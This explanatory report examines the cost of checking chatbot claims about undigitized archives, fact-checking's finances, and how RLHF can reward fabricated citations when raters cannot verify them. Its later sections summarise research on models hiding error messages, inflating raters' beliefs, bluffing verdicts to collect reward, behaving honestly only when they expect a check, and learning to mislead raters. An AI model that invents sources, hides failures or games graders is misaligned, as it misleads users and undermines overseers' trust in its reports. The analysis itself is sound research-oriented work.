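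If the letter is not online, the saving is small. Confirming Tarrant's claim at Kew cost £61 on the earlier assumptions, including £30 for an hour of reading. If a model transcribed the four pages and the checker took 141 seconds a page, Transcribe Bentham's rate, to compare the transcript with the copies, the reading would cost less than £5 and the total would fall to about £36. The catalogue search, page check and copying would cost the same, and the whole process would still take about 29 working days.

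Scanning could make the claim cheaper to refute, but only if many people need the same boxes. Suppose each of the 40 boxes that might hold the letter contains 500 pages. Photographing all 20,000 pages at £1.92 each would cost £38,400, and machine reading at the price for print would add about €600. A person could search 32 of the boxes for £1,440, so scanning would save money only after about 27 such searches.

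After that, each new search would cost almost nothing and would cover all 40 boxes. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the letter existed. Finding nothing would lower that chance to about 9%, even if the software missed the right letter one time in ten. Finding nothing in the search by hand would lower it to 17%. But archivists can't know in advance which 40 boxes the next 27 doubtful claims will be about.

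## What does fact-checking cost, and who pays for it?

Unlike archivists, who can't choose which doubtful claims reach their inboxes, professional fact-checkers can choose which claims to check. They work for newspapers, news agencies and non-profits, and publish verdicts on what politicians say and what people share online. Most of the evidence they need is recent and public, so their checks should be cheaper than a search for Tarrant's letter, but most of their organizations still struggle to pay for the work.

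### What a check takes

A fact-checker selects a claim, puts it in context, consults data and experts, writes up the findings with a rating, and distributes the article. NYU's *True or false* lists these steps, based on interviews with professionals.

Recent figures for how long fact-checking takes are scarce. The simplest checks take minutes. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used software tools to check claims in data-driven articles. They averaged six verdicts each in sessions of about 24 minutes, and 11.3% of the verdicts were "unverifiable". A professional who has to reach experts and defend a published verdict needs much longer.

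The size of fact-checking organizations gives a rough idea of the cost. The International Fact-Checking Network, the profession's main association, surveyed its members in February 2026 for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), and 141 organizations in 71 countries replied. About 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees. Three quarters had budgets under $500,000 for 2025, and 14% had less than $20,000.

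Suppose a team of five has $300,000 a year, each person works 1,500 hours, and a full check takes one person a seven-hour day. The team could publish about 1,070 checks a year at $280 each. If it spent the year on 48-hour searches like the one through 32 boxes of customs letters, it would finish 156.

Fact-checkers find far more claims than they can check in full. Full Fact, the UK's largest independent fact-checking organization, uses AI tools to scan the media and the internet. *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack* (Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the tools found an average of 240,437 pieces of content a day that Full Fact or other users could have checked. The tools discarded more than 99% of these as opinions, predictions, repeats or claims too abstract to matter, which left several dozen. Full Fact writes at most ten full checks a day.

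### Who benefits and who pays

A check costs the same whether ten people read it or a million, and almost all are free to read. In the network's survey, 96.4% of organizations had no paywall on any of their fact-checks. The person who made the false claim doesn't pay either. Economists call something like this a public good, which is hard to fund because people can benefit without contributing. The media executive Peter Erdelyi made this point at fact-checkers' annual conference in June 2026, and suggested selling to customers with a direct interest, such as insurers who want someone to monitor misinformation for them (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

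Even a published correction may not reach the people who saw the claim. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of fact-checking on social media. It finds moderate, often short-lived effects and concludes that the main difficulty is getting a correction to the right users in time.

A check costs less per use when people repeat the claim. Full Fact (2025) says it has seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on health service waiting lists with the number of cases, and that it can reuse its earlier research each time. Platforms can also reuse checks by using software to match them to new posts. Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield cite an EU report that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, labelled 27 million additional posts this way in six months of 2024. A $280 check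 applied to 10,000 posts would cost less than three cents a post.

This saving is rarely possible with chatbot claims about archives. The model may write about Tarrant for one user and about an invented harbourmaster at Hull for the next, so checking the first claim doesn't help with the second.

### What happened when Meta withdrew

From 2016, Meta paid news organizations to check posts on its platforms. In January 2025 it announced that it would end the programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. The Journal (2025), an Irish news site that had been a partner since 2018, said that neither it nor the other partners, more than 100 in all, had any warning.

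Many fact-checking organizations depended on money from Meta. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025) found that Meta supplied 45.5% of their revenue on average in 2024. The figure in the next survey, for 2025, was 34.3%. These averages are shaky because the shares for all revenue sources add up to 172% in the first survey and 128% in the second. The answers to a separate question about Meta are clearer. Of the 85 organizations that responded, 37.7% got more than half of their 2025 income from the company.

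Other funding fell at the same time. The closure of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, reduced media grants in many countries, and the average share of revenue from TikTok's fact-checking programme more than halved. In 2025, 45.3% of organizations reported lower revenue and 38.3% cut staff. Only 22.6% called their finances sustainable, and 76% said they were vulnerable or in crisis. Grants are now the largest source of income, and 56.9% of organizations get at least half their money from one source.

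Most fact-checking projects have survived so far. In its annual count, the Duke Reporters' Lab found 437 active projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. One that stopped, Logically Facts in Ireland, had lost its income from both Meta and TikTok.

Meta still pays partners in many other countries, but it sets the terms. The Wire's *Meta to slash fees of fact-checking partners in India* relays a report that the company was cutting fees there by a third to a half for six months.

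The surviving organizations also cover fewer subjects. The share that checked historical claims fell from just under 60% in 2024 to 40.1% in 2025, one of the two steepest drops of any topic. The network could not tell whether organizations had narrowed their scope deliberately or were doing less of everything. Most of the historical claims probably concerned history that people use in current political arguments, so even before the cuts, few checks would have required an archive visit.

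Meta would not have paid for a check of Tarrant's letter either. The company pays for articles linked to specific posts on its platforms, according to Dhaka Tribune's *How Meta's fact-checking program works* (2025). A chatbot's answer to one user is not a post, and few fact-checkers have a comparable arrangement with an AI company. Only 2.9% of organizations had a formal agreement with one in 2025, down from 5% the year before.

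### Why nobody would pick Tarrant's letter

Before a conference in June 2025, Cunliffe-Jones and Dudfield asked 70 leading organizations how they choose which claims to check. Potential harm was a factor for 93%, a large audience for 83%, an influential speaker for 81% and the feasibility of the check for 71%.

Only one person has seen the claim about Tarrant. Publishing a check could make matters worse by showing the claim to people who would otherwise never see it.

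It does little better on harm. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes three questions for judging whether a false claim could do specific damage:

1. Would people who believed it have a substantially false picture of the facts?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause the damage?
3. Could those people act on it, and would they want to?

If the bribe never happened, the answer to the first question is yes. But the only believer may be a family historian, who can do little with the claim except add it to a family tree. The model does include cases where one believer is enough to cause damage. In 2016, one man attacked a Washington pizza restaurant because he believed a conspiracy theory about it, but an invented bribe from 1843 is unlikely to provoke similar violence.

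Many AI-made falsehoods that fact-checkers choose to cover also score low for potential harm. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) applied the model to 112 Full Fact articles about content that AI had made or might have made. They judged that 66 of the claims had little or no potential for specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed them.

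If a minister quoted Tarrant's letter in a speech about border guards, the claim would reach a large audience and might do some harm, but it would still be difficult to check. Fact-checkers expect readers to be able to repeat their work. One interviewed for *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) said, "We must be able to verify everything by consulting the listed sources". A reader could consult folder 6 only by going to the archive or ordering a copy.

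A failed search would be hard to publish too. If Full Fact's staff searched 32 of the 40 boxes and found nothing, there would still be a 17% chance that the letter existed, on the earlier assumptions. Full Fact drops some inconclusive investigations, so its published checks lean towards claims with a definite answer. Published fact-checks are therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots invent archival evidence.

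### Community Notes

Community Notes, the system Meta chose to replace its US fact-checkers, began on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if people with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. The platform doesn't pay the writers or the raters.

Brandtzaeg and colleagues found that volunteers can annotate far more posts than professionals and often do it faster. But many notes never appear because they don't get enough support from people with differing views, and others appear only after the post has spread. Volunteers can write a note quickly, but opposing groups take longer to agree on it, especially when the subject is contentious. One of the reviewed studies found no significant difference between Community Notes and professional fact-checking in how much they reduced misinformation.

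For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers. Many liked the idea of Community Notes but thought the platforms had implemented it badly. They complained about delays on contested topics, anonymous contributors and patchy coverage outside some countries and languages. Fact-checkers have an interest in criticizing a free replacement, but the review found similar problems with timing and visibility.

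The notes' sources matter more for archival claims. Bozkurt and colleagues report that the notes most often cite posts on X and Wikipedia articles, neither of which is a primary source. For complex claims, the volunteers who write the notes frequently rely on professional fact-checks, so some of these free notes depend on research that somebody else paid for. If more fact-checking organizations close, volunteers will have fewer fact-checks to cite.

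A contributor who doubted the story about Tarrant would probably find nothing to link to. The voting rule wouldn't help much either. It is designed to stop one political side from approving its own notes, but left-wing and right-wing raters have no reason to disagree about a customs officer in Whitby. They could all approve a plausible note without seeing the letter.

Since June 2025, X has also let language models draft notes, which people still rate. This reduces the work of writing notes, but every extra note needs raters. Wikipedia's editors can at least ask another volunteer to consult an offline source.

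### Software that searches for evidence

Google DeepMind's SAFE, published in 2024, was an early attempt to automate the research. It split a chatbot's long answer into individual facts and looked each one up with Google Search. Rating claims this way cost about a twentieth as much as paying human annotators.

Fact-checkers have since adopted AI widely for parts of their work. In 2025, 53.3% of organizations in the network's survey had integrated AI tools, and 77.4% used AI to research or gather information. Only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead in their work within three years, down from 12.9% a year earlier.

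Newer tools can make careful checking faster. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that compares a scientific paper's claims with its evidence, sometimes by running the experiment. Ten graduate students reviewed papers under different conditions. With the system's report, they found 9.4 problems per paper in 24.8 minutes, or about 2.6 minutes per problem. Those in the slowest condition found 5.6 in 95.6 minutes, or about 17 minutes per problem.

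The computing cost averaged $3.20 a paper, or $14.40 in total for papers where the system completed an experiment. The times exclude the system's own work, because it had prepared its reports in advance. The system also made mistakes. When it reported something the students had missed in their own reviews, they accepted its judgement 84.6% of the time after looking at the evidence.

These savings depend on access to the evidence. In *FactReview* the paper was in front of both the software and the students. SAFE relied on web pages. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much access matters, in an experiment where an AI model reviewed drafts by another AI and the experimenters limited how many facts it could look up. Each limit applied to 25 drafts that contained errors:

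| Lookups allowed | Faulty drafts caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Nine lookups were enough to check every line. The same model caught nothing when it reviewed without lookups. A checker that can only search the web is in nearly the same position with Tarrant's letter, because no number of searches will show it what is in folder 6. It may still catch an impossible date or a collection that no catalogue lists.

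### The Catalini, Hui and Wu model

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, February 2026) offers a general theory of this situation, comparing two costs across the whole economy. The cost to automate a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience. As the two costs diverge, what the paper calls a "measurability gap" widens between the work AI can do and the work people can afford to check.

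They sort tasks into four zones. The examples in this table are from the Whitby case:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: working out what day of the week 9 March 1843 was | Runaway risk zone: describing what Tarrant reported that day |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing the binding of a letter book | Pure tacit zone: sensing that an official is hiding something |

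In the runaway risk zone, companies can profit from releasing unchecked output while other people bear much of the damage. A company gains from a check only if the check costs less than the chance of an error multiplied by what the error would cost the company. *Counting the Bandages* gave its AI reviewer a similar calculation, in time instead of money. Each lookup took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so spending 27 minutes on all nine lookups was worthwhile if more than 4.5% (27/600) of drafts were faulty.

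The same calculation shows why an AI company would leave Tarrant's letter unchecked. Suppose that a £24.92 catalogue search and page check would catch every false reference, and that each false reference takes up three hours of a library's time, which costs the library £90 at £30 an hour. If the company had to cover that £90, checking would save it money once more than about 28% of references were false (24.92/90). But the library bears the cost. If a false reference costs the company only £1 in lost goodwill, checking loses it money even if every reference is false.

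Evidence from fact-checking partly supports the model. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that 24% of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026 featured confirmed or suspected AI content, up from 8% a year earlier. Fact-checkers' budgets and staff shrank over much of that period. In *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) add that AI can also fake the websites and documents reporters use for checking, so reporters increasingly have to establish several other facts before they can establish one.

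But the model also predicts that as output becomes cheap, money will flow to whatever remains scarce, including reliable evidence and people willing to guarantee results. Yet more fact-checkers lost revenue in 2025 than in 2024. Scarcity raises the price of checking only if the people who need checking pay for it. A bank that wants a guarantee on the software it buys may do so, and Erdelyi's research suggests that most successful outlets now sell to consumers or businesses. Payment is less likely when the benefit is spread across everyone who might otherwise believe a false claim. Catalini and colleagues themselves want governments to treat verification infrastructure as a public good.

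Fact-checking also suggests that both money and human time limit verification. Logically Facts closed because it lost its funders, and its staff could have kept checking claims if somebody had paid them.

A more basic objection is that AI makes checking easier too. The students who used *FactReview* worked several times faster, and machines can now read much old handwriting. Catalini and colleagues accept that better tools can extend human oversight, but warn that using one AI to check another can create false confidence because both may miss the same errors.

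In the case of Tarrant's letter, confirming the claim at Kew originally cost £61, and machine transcription lowered that to about £36. If software also did the £15 catalogue search for a twentieth of the price, the total would fall to about £21, roughly a third of the original. If the cost of generating a claim fell by 90% over the same period, checking would still become more than three times as expensive relative to generation.

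The archive would charge £16 of the remaining £21 to find and copy the letter, and the wait would be no shorter. In the refuting version, where a person searches 32 boxes of unscanned paper, cheaper catalogue searching would save £14.25 out of £1,464.92, or about 1%.

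## What happens to the training signal when raters cannot check?

A rater who compares two chatbot answers for RLHF usually has to prefer one of them, whether or not anyone has looked in the relevant archive folder, while a fact-checking organization can skip a claim it can't afford to check. The effect on the chatbot depends on how the reward model turns these choices into scores and how hard the developer then trains the chatbot to score well.

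### From comparisons to rewards

The standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring items by the results of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a reward, r, and sets the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The probability P that raters prefer one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices. If raters compare the same two kinds of answer many times, the learned difference in reward is the log-odds of winning, ln(P/(1−P)).

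*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting a reward model to raters' choices as logistic regression on reward differences, and points out that the reward represents whatever raters based their choices on. The reward measures accuracy if raters choose the accurate answer, but if they can't tell which answer is accurate and choose the one that looks better sourced, it measures how well sourced an answer looks.

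### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Some rating errors are random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models an annotator who either works with full commitment or picks at random. Suppose committed raters who knew the truth would prefer an abstention to a fabricated reference 95% of the time. If half the raters picked at random, the abstention would win 72.5% of comparisons. Its learned reward advantage would shrink from 2.94 to 0.97, but the reward model would still rank the two answers correctly.

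Collecting more comparisons also reduces the effect of chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test in which random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The results still followed the scaling trend that the theory predicted, though slightly less closely, probably because noisy labels need larger samples to average out.

Errors that all favour the same kind of answer don't average out. If raters who can't check prefer a specific but fabricated citation to an abstention 70% of the time, increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 100,000 gives a more precise estimate of that 70%, which makes the wrong ranking more certain. A majority vote makes the error more frequent. If three raters each have an independent 70% chance of choosing the fabrication, it wins the vote 78% of the time.

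### A fabricated letter against an abstention

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose Tarrant's letter doesn't exist, and raters compare the answer citing it with the abstention. Raters who haven't checked prefer the fabrication 70% of the time. Raters who have seen the result of a check prefer it 5% of the time, because a few misread the result or dislike an unhelpful answer.

If the developer checks a random 2% of these comparisons, the fabrication wins

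0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.687,

or 68.7% of them. The learned reward advantage is ln(0.687/0.313), about 0.79. With no checks at all it would have been 0.85, so the checks have hardly changed it. If the developer checks a share a of the comparisons, the fabrication wins 0.70 − 0.65a of them. That falls to one half only when a reaches about 31%.

A catalogue search and page check at Kew costs £24.92, so checking 2% of 10,000 comparisons would cost about £5,000, and checking 31% about £77,000. Each result could take two weeks to arrive.

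Random selection matters here because raters left to themselves would check the claims that are easy to check. The reward model could then learn to penalize invented references to online documents while references to undigitized records kept their full advantage of 0.85. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) analyses feedback that is biased on only some questions and argues that a developer who can identify those questions should concentrate on them. For archival claims, a developer can roughly identify the biased questions by seeing whether the cited document is online.

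### How optimization amplifies a small advantage

The next stage of training can magnify this seemingly modest advantage of 0.79. Developers usually train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the policy's probabilities for different answers have changed.

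The best policy can be found exactly by multiplying each answer's starting probability by e^(r/coefficient) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The odds of fabricating over abstaining therefore rise by a factor of e^(advantage/coefficient). With a coefficient of 0.1, this factor is e^7.86, or about 2,600.

With a coefficient of 1, the factor would be only 2.2, which is simply the raters' own odds of 68.7 to 31.3. A coefficient of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. The same calculation for other shares of checked comparisons gives:

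| Comparisons checked | Fabrication wins | Reward advantage | Odds of fabricating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 0.85 | 4,800 |
| 2% | 68.7% | 0.79 | 2,600 |
| 10% | 63.5% | 0.55 | 250 |
| 20% | 57.0% | 0.28 | 17 |
| 30% | 50.5% | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 44.0% | −0.24 | 0.09 |

The result also depends on how often the starting model fabricates. If it fabricates once for every 999 abstentions, a factor of 2,600 raises its fabrication rate to 72%. If it starts at one in a million, the rate rises to about 0.3%.

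Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's false belief. They prove that training increases such a behaviour exactly when answers that show it are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers.

They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, generating more answers increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the others.

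That supports the direction of the effect in the Whitby example but not the figure of 2,600, because the exact solution assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization. Real training has neither, and developers can choose a larger coefficient.

A reward model that predicts raters well does not protect against the problem either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a reward into a part that tracks real quality and a spurious part. It gives a simple example in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive during training. In archival answers, the spurious part could be the presence of a box number.

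Shapira and colleagues also show that a few answers that raters overwhelmingly reject can outweigh many that they mildly prefer. A fabrication that loses 99.9% of its comparisons has log-odds of −6.9, enough to cancel eight fabrications that each win 70% of theirs. Under weak optimization, a few well-known fabrications could therefore reduce fabrication in general. Strong optimization favors the highest-scoring answers, so the policy can shift to fabrications that nobody has caught.

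### When raters see only part of what happened

The Whitby example assumes that raters prefer the fabrication. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) derives this kind of preference from what raters believe. In the paper's model, the human sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF then selects the policy whose results look best to the human, even if another policy's results are better. The argument extends to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains on the same comparisons without a separate reward model.

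In one published example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The human sees only a log, and a failed installation with its error hidden leaves the same log as no attempt. If the human isn't suspicious enough, they rate that log higher than one that shows the error, so the assistant learns to hide its failures.

Suppose a real archival citation is worth 1 to the user, an invented one −1 and an abstention 0. A rater who thinks there is an 80% chance that Tarrant's letter exists values the citation at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so they prefer it to an abstention. If the model invented the letter, the citation is worth −1 and the rater has overestimated it by 1.6. Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation, in which the trained policy causes more overestimation than the best policy and also looks better to raters.

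The opposite failure, overjustification, comes from raters who are too suspicious. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Suppose Tarrant's letter is real but the rater puts the chance at only 40%. The rater then values a plain citation at −0.2, although its true value is 1. Adding four paragraphs about the surrounding catalogue entries may convince the rater completely, but the extra reading time lowers the answer's true value to 0.8. Training favours the padded answer. It could equally teach the model to leave out the letter and rely on a weaker source that happens to be online.

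Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF favours a policy that isn't truly the best over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. They assume that what happened determines what the human sees.

The theory doesn't fit archives perfectly, because it assumes that the AI system sees everything and only the human has a partial view. A chatbot hasn't seen inside folder 6 either. At most, it may have some internal sign of whether it is recalling a source or making one up. But deceptive inflation is defined by its effect on the rater, so a model can meet the definition without intending to deceive anyone.

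Accurate expectations about the model's behavior would remove much of the problem. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and real performance would disappear if the human reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaved. A rater who knew that nine in ten of a model's archival references were invented would value the Tarrant citation at 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and choose the abstention. But that rater would also reject the one in ten references that were real, and someone would first have to check enough references to establish the rate.

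### Correcting for what raters believe

If the developer knows what raters believe, it can use that knowledge to reinterpret their choices. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated humans on four versions of their software examples. Reinterpreting the choices led to the best policy in three versions, while ordinary RLHF led to it in none.

But the same choices may fit several sets of values. Suppose the developer knows that the rater gave the letter an 80% chance of being real and valued the citation at 0.6. If x is the value of a real citation and y the value of an invented one, then 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.6. The true values, x = 1 and y = −1, satisfy this equation, but so do x = 0.5 and y = 1, which would make inventing letters the better policy.

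A comparison in which the rater holds a different belief can identify the true values. If the rater gives another citation a 50% chance and values it at 0, then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0, and only the true values fit both equations. Lang and Forré (2025) work out the general condition in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. Roughly, the beliefs behind the feedback must vary enough to cover every relevant combination of features. The paper replaces beliefs about whole sequences of events with beliefs about features, such as "the robot hand has grasped the ball", and proposes using AI models to estimate them.

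For archives, this approach would confirm that raters prefer real letters to invented ones, which few developers doubt. It would not show which letters are real, and the developer must know that to reward the right answers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the earlier result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if evaluation errors raise its score, relative to the best policy's, by at least as much as its true value falls short. In the Whitby example, the fabrication is worth 1 less than the abstention, and the rater's error raises its score by 1.6.

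One proposed remedy is a second AI system that reads the full record of what the first one did and earns a reward for exposing deception, while a verifier checks its accusations. The record might show that a chatbot cited a letter without searching any catalogue, which would be a good reason for suspicion, but it would not include the letter itself.

People also often rate an answer before they have experienced its consequences. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from partial observation, and archival answers can have both problems. A family historian may give the Tarrant answer a thumbs-up today and learn six weeks later that folder 6 is about coal duties.

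### How raters work in practice

Published accounts suggest that raters have only minutes for each comparison. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, 29 professional annotators each compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, which allows about 12 minutes per set, or four per answer. They could use any tools to check facts, but the catalogue search for Tarrant's letter alone would take about half an hour under the earlier assumptions.

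Other raters have had less time. An older Search Engine Land report, *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, describes limits of 60 seconds to several minutes per task. One rater described the problem as "three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

Whether raters need expertise depends on what their judgements are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgements to new cases, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. A judgement about whether Tarrant wrote a letter can only be evidence, and Coyne argues that evidence about facts typically requires some credentials, such as first-hand knowledge or expertise. A historian of the customs service might notice that the title "deputy collector" was wrong for 1843, but would still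 have to read the letter to know what it said.

Expert time is also expensive. The legal specialists recruited through one company for *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of ways to evaluate legal work, typically earned $100 to $150 an hour. They could skip any task outside their practice area.

Google's contractors reportedly lost a similar option around the launch of Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, earlier guidelines told them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise. Android Authority quotes the new guidelines as telling them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". For the Tarrant answer, those parts would be the grammar, the tone and whether it addressed the question.

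Developers often test the quality of ratings by checking whether raters agree. The *Cheems* project had two annotators judge each prompt independently, required 90% agreement and had them discuss their differences. Coyne considers agreement a suitable test when raters supply evidence about facts. But the test works only if the raters have access to those facts. Two people who have never seen folder 6 may agree perfectly because they both found the same box number convincing.

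### What the guidelines reward

Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human preferences, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. If two responses seem tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. Both rules favour an abstention about Tarrant.

But raters can mark a response as an "unwarranted refusal", and the lowest correctness score covers responses that skip the task without a good reason. Whether the abstention is unwarranted depends on whether the letter exists. A rater who finds the invented citation convincing could therefore penalize the honest answer while conscientiously following the guidelines.

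The preference scale has no option for "cannot tell". Raters choose one response as slightly better, better or much better, or mark both as invalid, which they should do only for egregious failures. They must also justify their choice in a sentence or two, without including any links they used for fact-checking, so the published reasons don't show which sources they consulted. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a broader gap in preference datasets, which typically record the prompt, the responses and the label, but nothing direct about the rater's condition or what the rater had seen before.

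Some projects let raters express doubt. The form in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, includes the option "Unsure/Flag for Review". Reported doubt can help identify claims on which raters disagree. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators judged whether source texts supported a model's claims. Their agreement score was 0.68 on claims where nobody reported uncertainty and 0.38 where at least one person did.

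A developer could leave the uncertain comparisons out of the dataset, but the reward model would still score archival answers during training and would have to extrapolate from the comparisons that remained. If raters usually preferred detailed, well-sourced answers in those comparisons because they could confirm them, an answer with an invented shelfmark may still earn a high reward.

Recording "cannot tell" as a tie would work better in the Whitby example. If raters did this for every unchecked comparison, the fabrication's win rate would be 0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.05, or 49.1%. The same 2% of checks would then be enough to make the reward favour the abstention, and training would lower the odds of fabricating by about 30% instead of multiplying them by 2,600. This only works if raters admit that they can't tell, which is difficult if their instructions or pay discourage it.

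### Rewards that a program can check

Developers don't need raters when a program can grade the answers. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program might run the model's code or compare its solution to a maths problem with the known answer. If this reward favours wrong answers, Shapira and colleagues would call that a fault in its specification, which a developer can look for and fix. When a reward based on human preferences favours wrong answers, it may be accurately reproducing what raters chose.

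But a program can often confirm only one of two verdicts. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied models that had to say whether code was correct. A failing test proves that code has a bug, but passing tests can't prove that it has none. They therefore gave a reward of b, without checking, whenever the model called code correct, and a reward of r when it called code buggy and supplied an input that made the code fail.

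Calling buggy code "correct" is a bluff that always earns reward b. An honest attempt earns r only if the model finds a working example. If it succeeds with probability p, the attempt earns pr on average, which is more than bluffing earns when pr/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on small models with logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. In some runs that started slightly below 1, the model also stayed honest, because it got better at finding proof before bluffing became dominant.

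Increasing the reward for honest verdicts helped only up to a point. When pr/b was 3, two code models labeled 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, and most of the rest as buggy.

Archival references have the same one-sided structure. A catalogue may show that box 14 doesn't exist, but it can't show that a letter inside supports the claim. Suppose a developer trains a model to vet references, with a reward of 0.5 for an unchecked verdict of "supported" and 1 for a verdict of "unsupported" with proof from a catalogue. If the model can prove the fault in 40% of bad references, rejecting one earns 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 for accepting it (pr/b = 0.8), so training will probably push the model towards accepting everything. Because most catalogues don't list single letters, the share of faults it can prove could be closer to 5%. The reward for a proven fault would then have to be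 more than 10, which might teach the model to reject references to real letters as well.

A developer could also reward a chatbot directly for citing boxes that exist. This would discourage the crudest fabricated references, but a chatbot that invented a letter in a real box would still get the full reward. The likely result is more citations to real boxes that don't support the claim, which are harder to detect than citations to boxes that don't exist.

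Success on checkable tasks also doesn't guarantee honesty elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of a model opposite beliefs about whether its grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. Early in reinforcement learning, the model broke an explicit promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other. Late in training, the gap was much larger, and the rate fell to 9% when the model believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test of whether it would falsify reports showed a similar pattern. A model like this might invent archival letters when it expects no check, even if it answers carefully when it expects one.

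No program can supply the whole reward for claims like the one about Tarrant, so training still depends on a preference between two answers. Developers increasingly use another AI model to choose between them. The model can judge thousands of comparisons in the time a person takes to judge one, but it also can't read what is in folder 6.

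## What have experiments found about raters who cannot check?

In the Whitby example, we assumed that raters who hadn't checked would prefer the invented letter 70% of the time. Experiments give some idea of how people judge answers they haven't checked, though none of those below uses undigitized records. In the best-known one, raters had the source but too little time to read it.

### Three minutes for a long passage

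Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Other people, working without a time limit, had already established the correct answers and written thorough tests for the programs, so Wen and colleagues could check the raters' verdicts.

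Thirty-five hired raters did the reading task, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had the passage and three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. For the programs, ten students experienced in the programming language had ten minutes per evaluation and could run the code on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones ($3 against $1.50 in the reading task), so they had an incentive to be accurate.

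Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models. One had learned from people's ratings of arguments about similar questions, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program.

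| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
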